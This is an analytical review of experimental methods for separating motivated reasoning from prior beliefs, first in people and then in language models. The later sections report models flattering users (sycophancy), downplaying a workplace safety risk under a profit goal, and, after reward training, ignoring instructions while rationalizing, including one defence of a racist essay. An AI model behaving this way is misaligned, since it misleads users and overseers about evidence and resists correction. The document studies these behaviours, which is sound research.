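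So random assignment can show that a wish distorts beliefs, but not how much of an existing political disagreement comes from wishes. Extrapolating from small stakes to large ones is also risky. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the bias grew by only about 3 points, which could be chance. If a small threat already produces most of the bias, a motive as strong as party loyalty might not distort beliefs much more than an assigned one does.

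The debating tournaments offer a rare direct comparison between assigned motives and prior political leanings. On two of the three measures, the side debaters had been assigned 15 minutes earlier made more difference than their own politics. This suggests that assigned motives aren't necessarily weak, although Schwardmann and colleagues sorted people only into left and right, and committed partisans might have differed more than these two groups did.

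## Presenting the same facts in another order or as hypothetical

The debaters all learned their side before they prepared, so their beliefs could have shifted because they thought about the motion one-sidedly or just because they had a side to defend. An experimenter can separate these causes by varying when people learn their stake. Half learn it before seeing the evidence and half afterwards, so everyone ends up with the same information. If the stake has a larger effect on the people who learned it before the evidence, it probably changed how they took in the evidence.

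### Why order doesn't matter to a Bayesian

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by successive likelihood ratios, and the product is the same in any order. Little and Nunnari point out that this holds even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a ballot measure is good. A report calls it good, and the report's author is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or someone who tossed a coin. If the voter first learns that the expert wrote the report, she stays at 50 percent until she reads it, then goes to 100. If she reads the report first, she goes to 75 percent, then to 100 when she learns who wrote it. If the author had tossed a coin, the voter would have ended at 50 percent in either order.

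If a motive acts while people are reading, it can matter whether they learn their side before or after they read the facts. In Little and Nunnari's model, people sometimes ignore or forget a fact, but they are more likely to retain a convenient one if they already know which answer suits them. Suppose people start at 50 percent and read a favourable fact with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the belief of anyone who retains it to 80 percent. If 80 percent of those who don't yet know their side retain it, their average belief will be 74 percent. Among those who already know their side, perhaps 90 percent of people arguing for the claim retain the fact, compared with 70 percent of people arguing against it. Their average beliefs will be 77 and 71 percent, a gap of 6 points.

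This prediction assumes that people who learn their side late don't then discard the inconvenient facts. If they did, the two orders would give the same result and the test would not detect the motive.

The test also can't detect a motive that acts only on the prior, as in Little's theorem, because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor has the same effect whenever it happens. If the experimenter assigns sides at random, this motive still creates a gap between the two sides, but the gap doesn't depend on when people learn their side.

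### Bargainers and paid advisers

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used this design to study why people fail to settle lawsuits. In each pair of participants, one played a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case. They wrote down what they thought would be a fair settlement and guessed how much a real judge who had read the same material had awarded, with a $1 bonus for guessing within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed to agree, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants.

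According to McAdams (1998), 94 percent of pairs settled when they learned their roles after reading the testimony, compared with 72 percent when they learned them before. The two sides' guesses about the award and views of what was fair differed only when they learned their roles before reading the testimony.

The result for guesses and fairness is less informative than it looks. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2006), shows that the late group made both judgments before learning their roles. Nobody in that group had a side yet, so the judgments of the two future sides could differ only by chance. Only the settlement rate really tests the effect of order. Even there, the late group had already written down an impartial estimate, which may have made them readier to compromise.

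*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they learned their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because differences in how people weighed the legal arguments could explain the whole fall in settlements. The original 22-point difference is probably too large, and the effect may not be real.

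*Creating Convergence*, a follow-up by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), suggests that people who know their side overlook evidence against it. All 49 pairs of business students learned their roles first, and half the pairs then listed the weaknesses in their own case. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the award was $4,676 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and $21,783 in the others. But the instructions also warned that judges' awards are often worse than disputants expect, which would give even an unbiased reader a reason to expect a worse award.

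*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) varied when paid advisers learned about their incentives. Little and Nunnari cite it among several studies in which an incentive mattered more when people learned about it before seeing the other information. An adviser who learns late which recommendation pays more can still choose it, but she has already formed an opinion of the options. The effect of learning late therefore mostly measures self-interest, and any additional effect of learning early suggests that the adviser also convinced herself that the recommendation was good. Little and Nunnari mention one exception, a 2025 study by Pace and colleagues about carbon emissions, in which participants made a consumption decision and the order of information had no similar effect.

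### Learning which party supports a measure

Little and Nunnari applied the order test to politics in two preregistered experiments, each with 1,500 Americans. They recruited Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, a website that finds research participants.

In the first experiment, each person judged six real state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Every measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could show some people two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and others the reverse, without deceiving anyone. Participants first reported how likely they were to vote for the measure. They then saw the endorsements and a short argument for or against the measure, in random order, and reported their support again.

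Some of the results could reflect either motivated reasoning or sincere trust in one's own judgment and party. People rated arguments about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the arguments agreed with their initial view. Support for the measure was about 12 percentage points higher when their own party's politicians endorsed it than when the other party's did, whereas hearing an argument for it rather than against it raised support by only about 5 points.

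Showing the endorsements first didn't increase their effect. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so an increase of more than about 1 point is unlikely.

This estimate is precise, but a motive couldn't have produced a large order effect here. In the preregistered analysis, among people who read the argument first, a favourable argument left support about 4 points higher than an unfavourable one. This suggests that each argument moved people about 2 points compared with reading no argument. If everyone who read the argument first took it fully into account, and everyone who saw the endorsements first ignored any argument that didn't suit their party, the order effect would be only about 2 points. On these assumptions, the study makes it unlikely that people ignored more than about half of the inconvenient arguments, but they could have ignored a quarter.

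Little and Nunnari also tested whether participants remembered phrases from the arguments. If a partisan motive affected what they took in, those who had seen the endorsements first should have remembered convenient arguments better. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its standard error was about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

The choice of measures may also have affected the results. Few people had strong feelings about them, which is why endorsements could change opinions. A measure on abortion might arouse a stronger motive, but most voters already know the parties' positions on it, so an experimenter can't choose when they find out.

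### Learning which side to argue

In the second experiment, participants wrote arguments for or against three ballot measures, with their side assigned at random. They could earn a bonus if the research team found their argument more persuasive than another participant's. Nobody saw party endorsements. Some learned their side before reading four short pieces of information about the measure, and others learned it afterwards. Everyone reported their support for the measure at the start, after each piece of information, and after writing.

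| What participants learned | Effect on support when learned after the other information | Effect when learned before | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own party endorsed the measure, rather than the other party | 12.5 points | 11.7 points | −0.8 (0.9) |
| They would argue for the measure, rather than against it | 7.1 points | 11.8 points | 4.7 (1.3) |

This time there was a clear order effect. It was about half as large, but still statistically significant, when participants estimated how many other people would support the measure and were paid for accuracy.

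The memory test again found only a small difference, which could be due to chance. People who learned their side early were 1.7 percentage points better at remembering information that helped it, relative to information that didn't, than people who learned it late.

In the reports after each piece of information, people who knew they would argue for the measure became about 2 points more favourable between the first piece and the fourth, relative to those who knew they would argue against it (p = 0.018). Both groups saw similar mixes of information, so this shift looks like one-sided interpretation. Little and Nunnari estimate that it accounts for about half of the order effect, though they hadn't preregistered this analysis.

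The other half may have a different cause. People who learned their side early moved towards it when they learned it and again when they wrote their argument. Those who learned it late did both at once and moved about as much as they would have from writing alone. Part of the extra shift could therefore come from separating the two steps. Researchers could test this with a third group that reads all the information, learns its side, reports its support, and only then writes.

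A rough calculation also suggests that one-sided reading wasn't the whole cause. Going from four unfavourable pieces of information to four favourable ones raised support by about 10 points, so each piece moved support by about 1.3 points. If people who learned their side late used every piece, and people who learned it early ignored every inconvenient one, the order effect would be about 5 points. One-sided reading alone could therefore produce the estimated effect of 4.7 points only if people who learned their side early ignored almost every inconvenient fact, which seems unlikely.

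People who knew their side while reading were also more selective about what they put in their arguments. Learning their side early increased the advantage of helpful over unhelpful information by about 2 percentage points. But someone who has to write an argument has a practical reason to look for useful facts, whether or not she wants to believe them. She may end up persuaded because she doesn't account for what she skipped. Little and Nunnari cite Zhang and Rand's *Self-Persuasion Does not Imply Self-Deception* (2025), which found that giving people an incentive to attend to certain information had an effect similar to that of assigning them a position to argue. An order effect among people preparing an argument can therefore occur because they want to win, even if they don't want to believe anything in particular.

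Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may do more than partisanship to activate motivated reasoning, and speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. The experiments can't establish that arguing has the stronger effect, because they also differed in other ways. Participants in the second experiment read four pieces of information instead of one, which gave a motive more opportunities to affect their reasoning, and they wrote an argument before reporting their final support. A closer comparison would show participants endorsements either before or after the same four pieces of information.

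### Memory, context and first impressions

Order can affect people's beliefs even when they have no stake in the answer. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so Little and Nunnari always put the endorsements or the assigned side first or last for both groups.

This doesn't remove every such effect. If people give extra weight to whatever they saw last, endorsements will count for more when they come second. With an endorsement effect of 12 points, 10 percent extra weight would add 1.2 points in the late group and could cancel out a motive's effect of the same size in the early group.

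Context can also help people remember. In a 1972 experiment by Bransford and Johnson, people better remembered vague sentences about sorting things into groups if they knew beforehand that the sentences described doing laundry. Someone who knows she will argue for a measure can likewise fit each supporting fact into her argument as she reads it, which makes those facts easier to remember.

First impressions are harder to separate from motives. A person assigned to argue for a measure may first think of a reason in its favour and then interpret ambiguous facts to fit. Little and Nunnari cite a model of confirmation bias by Rabin and Schrag (1999) as one way such order effects can arise. To check for this, an experimenter could ask another group to think of one reason for or against the measure, either before or after reading, without giving them a side to defend. If the order effect is just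 as large in this group, it can be explained without supposing that people wanted a particular answer.

### How many participants an order test needs

An experimenter who compares two groups of equal size can estimate the number of people needed in each with the formula

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose support has a standard deviation of 30 points across people and the experimenter wants to detect an effect of 5 points. Each group then needs about 565 people, or 1,130 in total.

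An order test compares the gap between the sides when people learn their side early with the gap when they learn it late. This takes four groups, and chance variation in all four affects the result, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Each group then needs about 1,130 people, or about 4,500 in total. Detecting an order effect of 2.5 points would require about 18,000 people in total.

Asking for people's opinions at the start can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In the arguing experiment, which collected 4,506 answers, the standard error of the order effect was 1.86 points without controlling for initial support and 1.07 with it. The control improved precision as much as tripling the sample would have. With the same improvement, the test that needed 4,500 answers would need about 1,500. An experimenter can also ask each person about several measures, although answers from the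 same person aren't fully independent. However, people who have already stated an opinion may stick to it to be consistent, which would shrink the effect.

### What people say a fact would change

In the order test, everyone takes the facts to be real. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, instead varied whether a fact was real or hypothetical. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on Prolific about five issues each, chosen at random from nine. For each issue, participants guessed a relevant figure, such as how many of the past 20 years were the hottest on record according to NASA. The survey then randomly assigned them to one of three groups for that issue.

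- The control group gave their opinions, for example on whether the government should take strong action on climate change.
- The informed group learned the true figure, which was 19 in this case, and then gave their opinions.
- The hypothetical group said what their opinions would be if they learned that the figure was 19, and did the same for two other values.

People in the hypothetical group said the true figure would change their minds, and their answers differed clearly from the control group's. But the opinions of people who actually learned the figure were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Lilley and Wheaton take the gap between the informed and hypothetical groups as a measure of motivated reasoning. The advantage of this approach is that researchers don't have to decide how much a temperature figure ought to affect someone's view of climate policy, because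 participants decide that themselves.

The gap would also appear if people didn't fully trust the survey. Suppose a participant's agreement with strong climate action would rise from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale if she were sure of the figure. If she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the survey reports it correctly, her agreement might reasonably rise to about 3.5. Lilley and Wheaton reduced this problem by attributing the figure to NASA in every group, so doubts about NASA should affect the real and hypothetical figures alike. But a participant may still doubt that the researchers are quoting NASA correctly, and the hypothetical question asks her to set that doubt aside.

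People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Someone who considers three possible figures in a row may feel she ought to give three different answers. Lilley and Wheaton suggest that people like to see themselves as open-minded. If so, the hypothetical answers may be the distorted ones, and the informed group may have reasonably decided that one statistic wasn't enough to change a political opinion.

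Lilley and Wheaton's main evidence for a motive is that the gap was larger for facts unfavourable to people's own political side. But they counted a fact as unfavourable to one side if it was further from that side's typical guess than from the other side's. Unfavourable facts were therefore also more surprising, and people have more reason to doubt a surprising figure.

A surprising fact could also produce a larger gap if people overestimate how much they will change. Suppose everyone changes their opinion by a fifth of what they predict. Someone surprised by the fact might predict a change of 1 point on the scale but change by 0.2, a gap of 0.8. Someone who had nearly guessed the figure might predict a change of 0.2 but change by 0.04, a gap of 0.16. The gap would be five times as large for the surprised person, although neither person had a motive.

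At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their actual opinions on two related questions, only one of which they had answered hypothetically. They mostly stood by their earlier answer to that question, but on the other they fell short of the predicted change almost as much as the informed group had. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that committing people to an answer in advance can prevent motivated reasoning, but only on exactly the same question. A simpler explanation is that people repeated their earlier answer to be consistent. If the commitment had made them accept the fact itself, it should also have affected the related question. When Lilley and Wheaton asked again a week later, the gap had grown on the question people had answered in advance, perhaps because some had forgotten what they said.

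Lilley and Wheaton overstate their evidence when they describe motivated political reasoning as "the norm, not the exception". The experiment shows that people change their opinions less than they say they would, but it can't separate a directional motive from distrust or poor self-prediction. To account for distrust, a researcher could ask people what they would think if this survey told them that NASA had reported 19, so that the hypothetical question matched the real message. A researcher could also use equally surprising facts on nonpolitical subjects to measure how far people fall short of their own predictions when they have no reason to prefer either answer.

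## Separating priors, deference and motives in language models

Researchers now attribute "motivated reasoning" to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model continues a text, called the prompt, by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one.

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt, so the same model can be tested in both arms of an experiment. It can, for example, judge a loan application with and without knowing the applicant's race, which a person can't do. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this to measure bias in single decisions. They wrote 65 yes-or-no scenarios in versions that differed only in a person's race and gender, plus a version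 that mentioned neither. Mentioning race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log odds of answering "yes" by an average of 3.85 in one direction or the other, enough to raise the probability of a "yes" from 50 to 98 percent. Some of this shift may come from the rewording, since removing gender also meant changing "he" to "they".

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased its average distance from the blind answer to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased the distance to 9.24. A control condition should therefore leave the information out of the prompt.

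Starting each run of a model in a new context removes differences in priors between groups, as well as any tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer. But the sample still includes only one model, however many runs there are. Anything the experimenter adds to the prompt may also provide evidence as well as a motive, just as a party label does for a voter.

### Reading beliefs without payment

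Researchers have no settled equivalent of payment for language models. A prompt can describe a prize, but it's unclear what effect the prize would have. Researchers instead infer a model's beliefs from its answers, using several methods that can give different results.

One way to measure a language model's belief is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for models that answer immediately, but asks reasoning models, which write out their reasoning first, to state a probability. A reasoning model's text may already have determined its answer, so the token probabilities would reflect only that line of reasoning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case. About half of the variation in the probabilities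 the models then stated depended on which line of reasoning preceded them.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. However, how often the model gives an answer may not match its confidence in that answer. A model that always picks the more likely option will say "yes" 100 times out of 100 whether it gives the claim a probability of 60 percent or 90 percent.

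Stated probabilities also have faults. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that most fall between 80 and 100 percent and most are multiples of five, which would hide a small shift. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a persistent gap between the confidence in token probabilities and the confidence models express in words, and says the verbal confidence is less reliable. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model's stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by its choices.

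Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision with given payoffs. One such decision was whether to take a bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't, which is worth taking if the event's probability is above 33 percent. For the best models, a single underlying number predicted most of the answers, and one stated probability supplied over 90 percent of that predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was described as a bet. For a strong model, it seems reasonable to ask for a probability and check a sample of the answers against bets.

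Yamin and colleagues propose a stricter check in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decisions, those decisions should add no information about the truth beyond what the probability already gives. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent chance of kidney disease and recommends testing half of them. If 40 percent of those it would test have the disease, and only 20 percent of the others do, the model based its decisions on information that its stated probability left out.

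### Four things called a motive

Researchers use "motive" to mean a goal written in the prompt, a persona the model is told to adopt, a tendency to please the user, or a disposition left by training. None of these requires the model to feel a desire. Experimenters can test whether the model's handling of evidence shifts towards whichever conclusion the motive favours. They can add or remove a goal or persona between runs. A tendency to please and a trained disposition are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so studying them means varying the user or comparing differently trained models.

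Papers also differ in what they call "motivated reasoning". *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) uses the term only for a bias that protects what the model already believes, which a model can have without any preference for the answer.

### Does a persona change the motive or the prior?

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political experiments, including the one by Bolsen and colleagues on a US energy law. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' average answers across conditions with people's. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Only three of 22 correlations differed significantly from zero, and the largest was 0.53. Many models often declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers in all four studies.

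This is a good reason not to use these models as substitutes for survey respondents, but it is weaker evidence about motives. The main runs didn't assign the models a party, so an appeal to party loyalty was unlikely to have much effect. The models' priors about energy policy may also have differed from the public's. Even if the models had closely matched human respondents, the result would have been ambiguous, because the experiments date from 2013 to 2016 and the models may have learned about the policies, or the studies themselves, in training.

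Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic profiles for one of the studies, and the answers still didn't match people's. Other researchers have found that personas do shift models' answers, but a persona brings many beliefs with it. A model told to answer as a conservative Republican will presumably adopt that person's expectations about gun bans as well as their opinions of newspapers. If the model then misreads a table showing that a ban reduced crime, either those expectations or a wish for a particular answer could be responsible. The persona might also make the model worse at reading tables. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models scored 33 percent lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, although the tasks gave neither persona a side to favour.

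Experimenters can give a language model personas of people who would be hard to recruit, such as someone who hopes that gun bans reduce crime but expects them to increase it. Crossing two hopes with two expectations gives four personas. If the model's errors change with the hope while the expectation stays the same, they look more like the effect of a motive than of a prior.

Language models can produce biased updating on request, so a model's biased response could still be an imitation of a motivated person. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) put formulas for belief updating in the prompt and asked models to apply them to evidence from old London trials. Large models could approximate both Bayes' rule and a rule the paper calls motivated updating, in which the reader's belief moves only part of the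 way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. Elsewhere in this literature, that would usually count as conservatism.

A role can also change the task. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), had models summarize court cases for different readers. Summaries for a defence attorney leaned slightly towards facts that helped the defendant. A good assistant would do the same, whatever it concluded about the defendant's guilt. To learn what the model believes, a researcher would have to ask it separately how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

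Researchers can assign an identity to a model more easily than to a person. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to put either "GPT" or "Gemini" (the name of Google's model) next to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. It favoured neither name when the prompt didn't state its identity. When it was told it was ChatGPT, 94 percent of its pairings favoured GPT, compared with 0.2 percent when it was told it was Gemini. The preference also followed the assigned identity when the rival was a fictional model called Kingo, so existing opinions of the companies can't explain it.

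Lehr and colleagues argue against role-play as an explanation because Gemini's preference persisted when it was told to be neutral and unbiased. But Christian and Mazor found that models often fail to disregard information when told to, so role-play might also persist despite the instruction. Also, the task involved pairing words, which is fairly different from judging evidence.

### A user's opinion is also evidence

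Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants. Many tests measure only whether the model's answer changes when the user states a view. *Pander Score* (2026), by Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, measures the slope of the model's expressed log odds against the confidence implied by the user's question. A positive slope shows deference, but some deference may be correct, because people's beliefs are often right.

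*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) tries to separate directional motives from differing priors by comparing a model's posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other stated probabilities. For each question, the model states its prior for an outcome X, the probability of some evidence if X is true and if X is false, and its posterior. The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether a culture would accept it.

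The model gives its posterior in three versions of the prompt. One contains no opinion, in another a stranger with a common first name predicts X, and in the third the user makes the same prediction.

Suppose a model gives a claim a prior probability of 40 percent, and gives the evidence a 60 percent chance if the claim is true and 30 percent if it is false. Its posterior should be 57 percent. If it states 65 percent without seeing the user's opinion and 78 percent after seeing it, its error grows from 8 points to 21. If it instead states 45 percent and then 58 percent, its error falls from 12 points to 1, although the opinion raised its answer by the same 13 points. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally increased the error of models that had updated too much on the evidence and reduced the error of those that had updated too little, and they describe the latter as being right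 for the wrong reason.

The 57 percent figure, however, leaves out the user's opinion. If users are right 60 percent of the time, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the posterior should be 67 percent. In that case, about half of the apparent 21-point error was a reasonable response to evidence.

The comparison with a stranger deals with this better. The table shows the average change in log odds for four models. A change of 0.40 raises a belief from 50 to 60 percent.

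| Model | Stranger's opinion | Extra change if the opinion is the user's | Total | Total when asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o mini deferred to a stranger nearly as much as to the user, while Llama shifted only when the opinion was the user's. The method of asking also matters. Mistral looked more deferential than GPT-4o mini when asked once and much less so when asked five times.

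The stranger is a fair control only if the model has reason to consider the user and the stranger equally well informed. A user who asks how a negotiation will end may have taken part in it and know more than the stranger, so the extra change can overstate sycophancy. It can also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one stranger may hint at the user's own view, so the response to the stranger might include some sycophancy.

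Stating how often the user and a stranger are each right would help separate deference from motives. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being true, and someone who is right 60 percent of the time says it's false. The model should lower its estimate to 61 percent. If it does so for a stranger but drops to 40 percent for a user with the same stated record, it is treating the user as if they were right 78 percent of the time.

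*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on exam questions they had answered correctly, adding a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when its source was described as more accurate, and they followed credible sources more often than the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

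The researchers also varied who would see the answer. The user's mistaken claim had about the same effect when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. This is evidence against the idea that models change their answers to please whoever is reading. Models could still have a habit of agreeing with users, rewarded in training, that doesn't depend on who reads the answer. In both conditions, the researchers also told the model that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any effect of the audience.

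Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is mostly a general tendency to revise answers, applied too strongly to users. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. They adopted answers from a reliable source 27 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy because it rarely revises its answers, even when the source is reliable. In two smaller models, removing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

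These tests concern a model's judgments, which are separate from agreement in tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that a model can praise or validate a user without changing its underlying judgment, much as a partisan can voice support for a claim without believing it.

### A profit goal in the prompt

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an ordinary business goal changes how models judge a safety risk. Eight models from different companies played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. In each run, the model read one ambiguous document, such as a report that workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, with a reassuring comment from the safety coordinator. Some prompts also contained a paragraph that began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned against both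 needless escalation and missed risks.

Across 3,600 runs, the profit paragraph raised the share of answers that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The models also rated the same evidence as less severe. They rated a risk as "low" in only 0.3 percent of runs without a profit goal, but did so more often with one.

So argues that the severity ratings rule out a purely strategic adjustment, in which a model sees the same risk but decides not to act. That would follow if "severity" meant the same thing in every prompt. The form offered only high, medium and low, and So acknowledges that it didn't distinguish harm to workers from impact on the business. An assistant with a profit objective could reasonably rate the impact on the business.

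For this reason, So relies more on the recommendation to inform the board, but that is an even less direct measure of belief. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that the injuries reflect a serious hazard. If missing a hazard is four times as bad as a needless review, the model should inform the board whenever the chance exceeds 20 percent. If the profit goal makes needless reviews count for more, so that a miss is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33 percent and the model should no longer inform the board, even though its belief hasn't changed.

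In a further experiment with four models, So removed the warnings and tried other goals. Goals of growth and efficiency each raised acceptance of the reassurance by 9.7 points, a profit goal by 8.3 and "sound business judgment" by 7.2. A safety goal changed it by only 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 6. According to So, a model that was merely following instructions would have become more cautious under the safety goal, but a model whose goal distorted its reading of the evidence would have done the same. Perhaps the safety goal had little effect because the company policies in every prompt already told the model to escalate worrying safety trends.

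The models' written reasoning could reflect either rationalization or a sincere application of the new profit goal. Over 99 percent of runs acknowledged the risk with or without the goal. With the goal, the share of runs that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24 to 36 percent, and the share that used them to support escalation fell from 56 to 46 percent.

The effect also varied a lot across the eight models. Three barely changed, and two shifted by more than 15 points. With such a small sample, one of So's statistical checks gave a p-value of 0.06, so it isn't clear how far the average would apply to other models.

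A probability question would separate belief from policy. Under every goal, the researcher could ask for the chance that the plant will have at least four injuries next quarter. That question means the same thing whether the assistant serves profit or safety. The order test is harder to adapt, because a model that reads the goal after the document can still reread the document before answering. To copy the human design, the model would have to write down its probability before seeing the goal. Even with these changes, a design like So's, in which models judge one document at a time, would miss some of the ways a goal can influence an agent that chooses its own analyses.

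### Goals left by training

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, instilled the goal through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They trained separate copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to recommend safe options, recommend risky options, prefer immediate rewards, prefer delayed rewards, or comply with harmful requests. They then added instructions to do the opposite of what each copy had been trained to do.

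Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these instructions less and less. In their written reasoning, they increasingly misread the instructions or played down reasons to obey them. One copy argued that a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to demand change. A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the scores rose steadily. On 50 examples that one of the researchers also scored, the two scores matched exactly on 27 and were within one point on 46.

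Training copies of the same model in opposite directions resembles randomly assigning a motive, which researchers can't do with people's politics. It shows that the reward caused the change, but it is less clear whether the reward created a motive or a prior. Many training methods reward certain answers and penalize departures from the original model, which they measure with Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Little's model does. Their ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to a multiple of its reward, which is the same form as Little's formula for motivated belief. For example, if a model recommends the risky option 20 percent of the time and training multiplies the odds by 16, it will recommend that option 80 percent of the time. A model that had learned to expect "risky" to be the correct answer to such questions would behave the same way.

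The reasoning scores don't settle this, because the scoring model saw both the instructions and the reasoning, which often ended in breaking them. It may have rated the reasoning as motivated partly because the conclusion was wrong. The main prompts also had the model first state the answer it considered correct and then work through the instructions, which encourages justification after the fact. Without that first step, the models followed the instructions more often, though the trend usually remained. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars.

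Researchers could ask the trained copies which option the instructions favour, without asking for a recommendation. If a copy answers correctly but misinterprets the same instructions when making a recommendation, training hasn't simply removed its ability to interpret them. Probes of internal activity might also show whether the model represents its preferred answer before it starts reasoning.

### An illustrative protocol

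The test that Thaler used on people can be adapted to models. In a hypothetical version, the model estimates how many passengers used a small railway station last year, a figure it is unlikely to know. A campaign to keep the station open would benefit from a high number, and a campaign to close it would benefit from a low one. Every prompt describes both campaigns and explains that a coin toss decided which one the model is to help, so the assignment isn't evidence about the number.

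1. With the goal in the prompt, ask in separate runs whether the figure is more likely to be above or below various values, swapping the order of the options. The value at which the two are equally likely is the model's median, say 40,000.
2. In a new run with the same goal, report a message that the true figure is above 40,000, or that it is below. Explain that a coin toss chose the source, and that one source always tells the truth and the other always says the opposite.
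3. Ask for the probability that the message is true. Say that only an auditor who scores accuracy will see the answer.
4. Repeat both stages without a goal, and with many other questions.

As in Thaler's experiment, the right answer is always 50 percent.

| Goal is to keep the station open: "above" / "below" | Goal is to close it: "above" / "below" | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | The goal had no effect, or the model solved the puzzle |
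| 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | The goal changed how the model judged the message |
| 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | The median was too low, or the model favours "above" |
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | The model tends to believe any source |
| 65 / 35 | 45 / 55 | The goal had an effect, and the model also favours "above" |

In the last row, the gap between the two messages is 30 points under one goal and −10 under the other. The effect of the goal is half the difference between these gaps, or 20 points. The tendency to favour "above" is their average, or 10 points.

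The medians matter too. If they are 44,000 under one goal and 36,000 under the other, but every message gets 50 percent, the goal has affected only the first estimate. This kind of motive looks like a prior in Little's theorem, and only the random assignment shows that it is a motive.

If the effect appears when the campaign will read the answer but not when an auditor will, this suggests that the model is writing what its client would like to hear. If the effect persists with the auditor, the model may still be role-playing a partisan. Telling the model that a colleague works for the campaign would show whether mentioning the goal is enough to produce the effect. To test for sycophancy, the researcher can replace the goal with a user who hopes the station stays open but offers no opinion about the number of passengers, since an opinion would give the model more evidence about that number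 than a hope does.

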